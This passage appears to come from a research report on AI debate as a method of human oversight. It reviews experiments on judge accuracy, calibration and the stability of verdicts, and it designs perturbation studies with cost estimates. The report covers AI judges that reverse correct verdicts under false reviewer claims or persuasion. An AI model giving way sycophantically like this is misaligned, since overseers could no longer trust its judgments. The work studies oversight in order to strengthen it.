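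## Human judges in AI debates: what has been measured and how to measure the rest

Experiments on debate have mostly measured how often a human judge picks the right side. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. The debaters argued over hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories, and each question had one right answer and one wrong one. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations, which on average covered 3.5% of the story.

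In 154 debates between people, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. In another 96 sessions, the judge heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and accuracy was 74%. Researchers use this second setup, called *consultancy*, as a baseline because it resembles relying on one AI system that may be misleading you. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

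Judges stated a probability on every turn and decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round, so they did best by reporting their true belief. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for the answer that debater defended. A debater who raised that probability from 40% to 50% therefore gained whether or not the verdict changed. If the system learning from the nurse were scored this way, it would gain from improving a 60 to a 75 as well as from moving her past her cut-off.

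The judges' final probabilities differed from their actual success rate by an average of 11 percentage points in debates between people, and by 16 or 17 points in the other settings. In debates between people, judges who were less than 90% sure tended to be right more often than they predicted. Those who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

The probabilities from each turn come closest to a response curve in any of these experiments. But every round brought new arguments, and nobody knows how far those arguments should have moved the judge. A jump from 55% to 90% might be an overreaction to a stray phrase or the correct response to a decisive quotation. Michael and colleagues looked for "last-minute swings", in which a judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, before anyone could answer her new reasoning. These accounted for 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates,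 or about two cases.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection, with language models as debaters. People judged more accurately than language models in every setup. Human judges were again better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and they were underconfident. Their underconfidence suggests that their ratings moved too little as the arguments came in, like ratings of strong cards, but it is an average over whole debates, so it can't show where a rating jumped.

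### Verdicts can move while accuracy stays put

People know nothing about a story they haven't read, but they often already have opinions about the questions an AI system might debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

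Their confidence was less impressive. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so judges who had read a debate did only slightly better than that.

The largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants across five setups. The questions came from ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each participant judged one debate or consultancy, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of at most 100 words. In the basic debate setup, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

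| | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy | Verdicts reversed by debate | Verdicts reversed by consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | 84% | 74% | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70% | 60% | 26% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues | 58% | 49% | 25% | 43% |

The last two columns show that many people can change their verdicts while accuracy barely changes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, yet 34 of 80 people reversed their verdict, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. Debate reversed fewer verdicts, mostly from wrong to right. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who started out right.

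Some of those reversals may have had nothing to do with the arguments. Average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, so many people were close to guessing, and a person who guesses twice will often give two different answers. Neither study had a control group that answered the question again without seeing a debate.

Rahman and colleagues found one pattern consistent with a cut-off. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. If verdicts flip at a cut-off, the same shift in belief will flip more verdicts among judges with low confidence, because they start closer to it. The pattern supports a cut-off only weakly, because confident judges may also be more stubborn or more careless.

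None of this measures stability. Suppose two judges are each right in 84 of 100 debates, and someone rewords one sentence in every transcript. The first judge repeats all her verdicts, while the second changes ten, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Both are still right in 84 debates, and their calibration might not change either.

To see how judgments respond to a small change in the evidence, an experimenter has to give people two versions of the same transcript, and these studies weren't designed to do that. In Carro and colleagues' basic debate setup, there were 92 people for 100 possible questions, an average of less than one person per question.

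### The call for perturbation experiments

AISI's *Cognitive Science*, an agenda for research on human supervision, also proposes testing stability by making small changes. Because it may not be possible to prove that a protocol is stable, AISI asks researchers to "conduct empirical experiments with human subjects to examine the effects of small perturbations". It lists this request under new questions on which it knows of no earlier work, although the same page cites the studies by Michael and Rahman. AISI also says that nobody has tried prover-estimator debate with human participants.

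As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a perturbation experiment on human debate judges. The study by Carro and colleagues comes closest because it tracks how individual people change their minds, but it compares whole protocols rather than changing one detail within a protocol. Voudouris and colleagues describe the cognitive and social properties of human judgments in AI training as "strikingly under-examined".

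*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that current debate protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask, which is why the gap matters. In AI safety research, a subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree about that no matter how finely the debaters divide the problem.

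The data could also help theorists design better protocols. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. It also proves that no protocol for this class can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. A substantially better protocol would have to assume something more about how those answers behave. If people's answers to similar questions vary in a regular way, that regularity might provide a starting assumption.

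### How often AI judges change their verdicts

Experimenters know much more about the stability of AI judges than of human judges, because they can ask a language model the same question repeatedly without its earlier answers affecting the later ones. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a chatbot's answer was safe or whether a text was written by AI. Most of the items were deliberately borderline.

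| What the researchers did | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Asked exactly the same question again | 1% to 12%, depending on the model |
| Added a random string and told the model to ignore it | 2% to 12%, depending on the model |
| Swapped the order of two opposing arguments | 2% to 6%, depending on the model |
| Expressed mild doubt once | 14% on average |
| Claimed once that three independent reviewers disagreed | 32% on average |
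| Repeated that claim for ten turns | 44% on average |
| Had another model argue against the verdict for ten turns | 55% on average |

(The four averages are for yes-or-no verdicts.)

The paper's headline figures are higher. It reports that scripted pushback changed 25–71% of verdicts, but that range matches only the results for the false claim about reviewers on yes-or-no tasks. Its figure of 62–91% for an AI persuader counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. Choosing borderline items also raised the rates. With an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the claim about reviewers changed 16% of verdicts instead of 29%.

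Yes-or-no verdicts tended to flip at the first challenge or not at all, while ratings on a five-point scale drifted over several turns. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined a change, because they ignored rating changes of a single point.

Of the answers that changed under scripted pressure, between 56% and 63% went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those that changed under an AI persuader. *Jagged Judges* treats this as a sign that sycophancy outweighs honest reassessment in the models. But a judge that is right 60% of the time and flips at random will also make 60% of its changes from right to wrong, so the figures for scripted pressure may only reflect the models' initial accuracy.

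The Meta researchers chose not to test rewording, because a paraphrase of a safety policy can change what the policy forbids. Some evidence on rewording comes from law. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Choi in which GPT-4.1 answered 2,000 rephrasings of each of five contested legal questions. The results varied too much between questions for a single average to describe any of them well. The verdict flipped in at most 3% of rephrasings for two of the questions, 2–9% for a third, and 28–52% and 31–47% for the other two.

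Close calls also seem to explain the highest rate at which verdicts changed without any challenge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an AI judge compared two models that the researchers had chosen because they were almost evenly matched, and 21.2% of its results for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that AI judges rarely changed their verdicts when asked again in neutral terms but could reverse them when challenged. The judges' stated confidence didn't predict which verdicts would reverse.

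### Why people need their own tests

These results matter because a model would stand in for the human judge during most of the training, but they are a poor guide to how people would respond. *Jagged Judges* has no human comparison group, though three people had labeled each item in one of its datasets. The claim about reviewers changed 37% of the models' yes-or-no verdicts on items where those people had split two to one, compared with 27% where they had been unanimous. So people and models may find the same items hard, but this doesn't show that the claim would change people's verdicts as often.

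When people and models judged the same debates, their accuracy sometimes moved in opposite directions. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised people's accuracy by 16 points but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. Similarly, in the tweet-labeling experiments, one change of layout made models label tweets "offensive" more often and people less often.

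The tests also don't measure how judges respond to a small change in the evidence, such as one subclaim in a debate going from 79% likely to 81%. A random string contains no evidence, while a false report that three reviewers disagree is a large piece of bad evidence.

### Designing the missing experiment

Suppose two AI systems debate whether two medicines are safe to combine. The experimenter prepares several versions of the transcript, each changed in one place:

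- The debaters agree that the largest safety study is 79% likely to be sound, or 81% likely.
- The side arguing for safety includes one weak extra argument, such as a single patient's good experience, or leaves it out.
- The transcript describes a checking service as right 80 times in 100, or as wrong 20 times in 100.

The weak argument is there because supporting evidence sometimes backfires, as it did with mock jurors.

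A computer assigns each judge a version at random. She gives her verdict first, then her probability that the combination is safe, then her probability that the safety study is sound. The last rating shows whether she noticed the change. If verdicts jump between versions, the probability of safety shows whether belief jumped too or only crossed the judge's cut-off for calling the combination safe. Another group should give only a verdict, in case asking for ratings changes the verdicts.

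Some judges should come back a few days later. Half would see the same transcript again, to measure within-judge noise, and half would see the altered one. Only reversals in the second group beyond the rate in the first would count as an effect of the alteration.

Measuring a curve for each judge takes more answers per person, but using ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts makes this practical. Suppose one judge's ratings of the same transcript vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. To detect a 20-point jump in her ratings between 79% and 81%, she would need to rate about four transcripts at each level. With yes-or-no verdicts, she would need to judge about 25 at each level to detect a rise in her yes-rate from 30% to 70%.

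A judge who gives four ratings at each of seven levels, say 60%, 70%, 75%, 79%, 81%, 85% and 90%, rates 28 debates. Each debate should concern a different pair of medicines, so that she doesn't recognize it. Across judges, each pair should appear at every level, so that an unusually persuasive transcript doesn't distort the curve. With 100 judges, the experimenter could estimate the share whose ratings jump with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, if the true share is near the 21% of researchers who showed a cliff at p = 0.05.

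### Comparing the results with K and ρ

The wording test measures δ, the change in the yes-rate between two wordings. The conclusion of a doubly-efficient debate can then change by at most *K* times δ.

The stated-probability test is relevant to ρ only if a person decides whether the subclaims support the conclusion. The experimenter can then compare ρ with the change in that person's yes-rate divided by the change in the subclaim's probability. If the yes-rate rises from 40% to 60% as the subclaim goes from 79% to 81%, the ratio is 10. A protocol designed for arguments with a ρ of 4 would then rely on a judge who magnifies small errors more than the protocol's proof allows. A low ratio would be only partly reassuring, because ρ also covers errors in several subclaims at once. To test for those, the experimenter has to change the probabilities of several subclaims together.

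An example from Li and colleagues would make a good extra condition. If a debater cites two thirds of the relevant papers in support of a claim that needs only a majority, a debater who is lying about the claim must be lying about at least a quarter of the cited papers, so an opponent who checks one of those at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If the debater cites only 50 of 99 papers, a lie about one of them is enough to change the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it. In their protocol, the opponent wins by showing that an argument is this fragile.

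An experimenter could show people summaries of 99 papers and vary how many support a claim, comparing 50 with 49 and 66 with 65. Under a strict majority rule, the verdict flips in the first comparison and stays the same in the second. People might instead change their judgments only slightly in both, or treat 50 of 99 as inconclusive from the start. In either case, the rule would overstate how fragile the argument is when people judge it.

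### Sample sizes and costs

To compare the yes-rates of two groups who each see one version, the experimenter needs about

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*)/δ²

people in each group. Here *p* is the yes-rate and δ is the smallest shift worth detecting. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real shift.

The table uses a yes-rate of 50%, which requires the most people. A yes-rate of 75% requires three quarters as many. The cost estimate assumes that each debate takes 11 minutes, the average in Rahman and colleagues' study, and that judges earn £16.93 an hour, the average that Carro and colleagues paid in their basic debate setup. That comes to about £3.10 per judgment.

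| Shift in the yes-rate | People in each group | Pay for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | £600 |
| 10 points | 393 | £2,400 |
| 7 points | 801 | £5,000 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | £9,700 |
| 2.5 points | 6,280 | £39,000 |
| 1 point | 39,250 | £240,000 |
| 1/600, or 0.17 points | 1.4 million | £8.8 million |

Real costs would be higher because recruitment platforms charge fees and some participants are careless or hurried. Carro and colleagues removed such participants and kept 507 of about 690.

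An ordinary research grant could therefore pay for a study that detects shifts of five points or more, including wording effects as large as the seven-point layout effect on tweet labels. It could also pay for the 100 individual curves, which would take about five hours and £87 per judge, or £8,700 in all. Detecting a 2.5-point shift, the tolerance of doubly-efficient debate under its looser constants, would take a well-funded project. Testing the published proof's tolerance of 1/600 is impractical, because it would take 2.8 million judgments to test one change to one question. Existing studies are far too small for any of these measurements. If Carro and colleagues had split their 92 basic-debate judges between two versions, they could have reliably detected only shifts of about 29 points or more.

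Showing that people fail a strict tolerance takes far fewer people than showing that they meet it. A clear five-point wording effect would prove that the wording shifts answers by more than 1/600, and finding it takes about 3,100 people. If the same experiment found no difference, the true shift could still be as large as 3.5 points in either direction. In a plan with a *K* of 10, the conclusion could then move by as much as 35 points.

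Showing both versions to every judge can reduce the number of judgments needed. If the change makes 7.5% of judges switch from no to yes and 2.5% switch from yes to no, a net shift of five points, about 310 people judging twice would be enough to detect it. But the reduction depends on judges being consistent. If half of them would reverse their verdicts even without the change, the experiment needs about 1,570 people judging twice, as many judgments as before. People may also recognize the transcript and repeat their old answer, or look for what changed.

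Choosing which questions to test is harder, because the K-Lipschitz condition depends on the largest shift on any question, and a debater trained to win will look for it. Testing 100 questions for 20-point shifts would take 19,600 judgments and cost about £61,000. Around five of the 100 would show a statistically significant shift by chance, and the largest measured shifts would tend to exceed the true shifts. The experimenter should therefore retest the few questions with the largest shifts, using new judges. Retesting five of them for five-point shifts would add 15,700 judgments and about £49,000.
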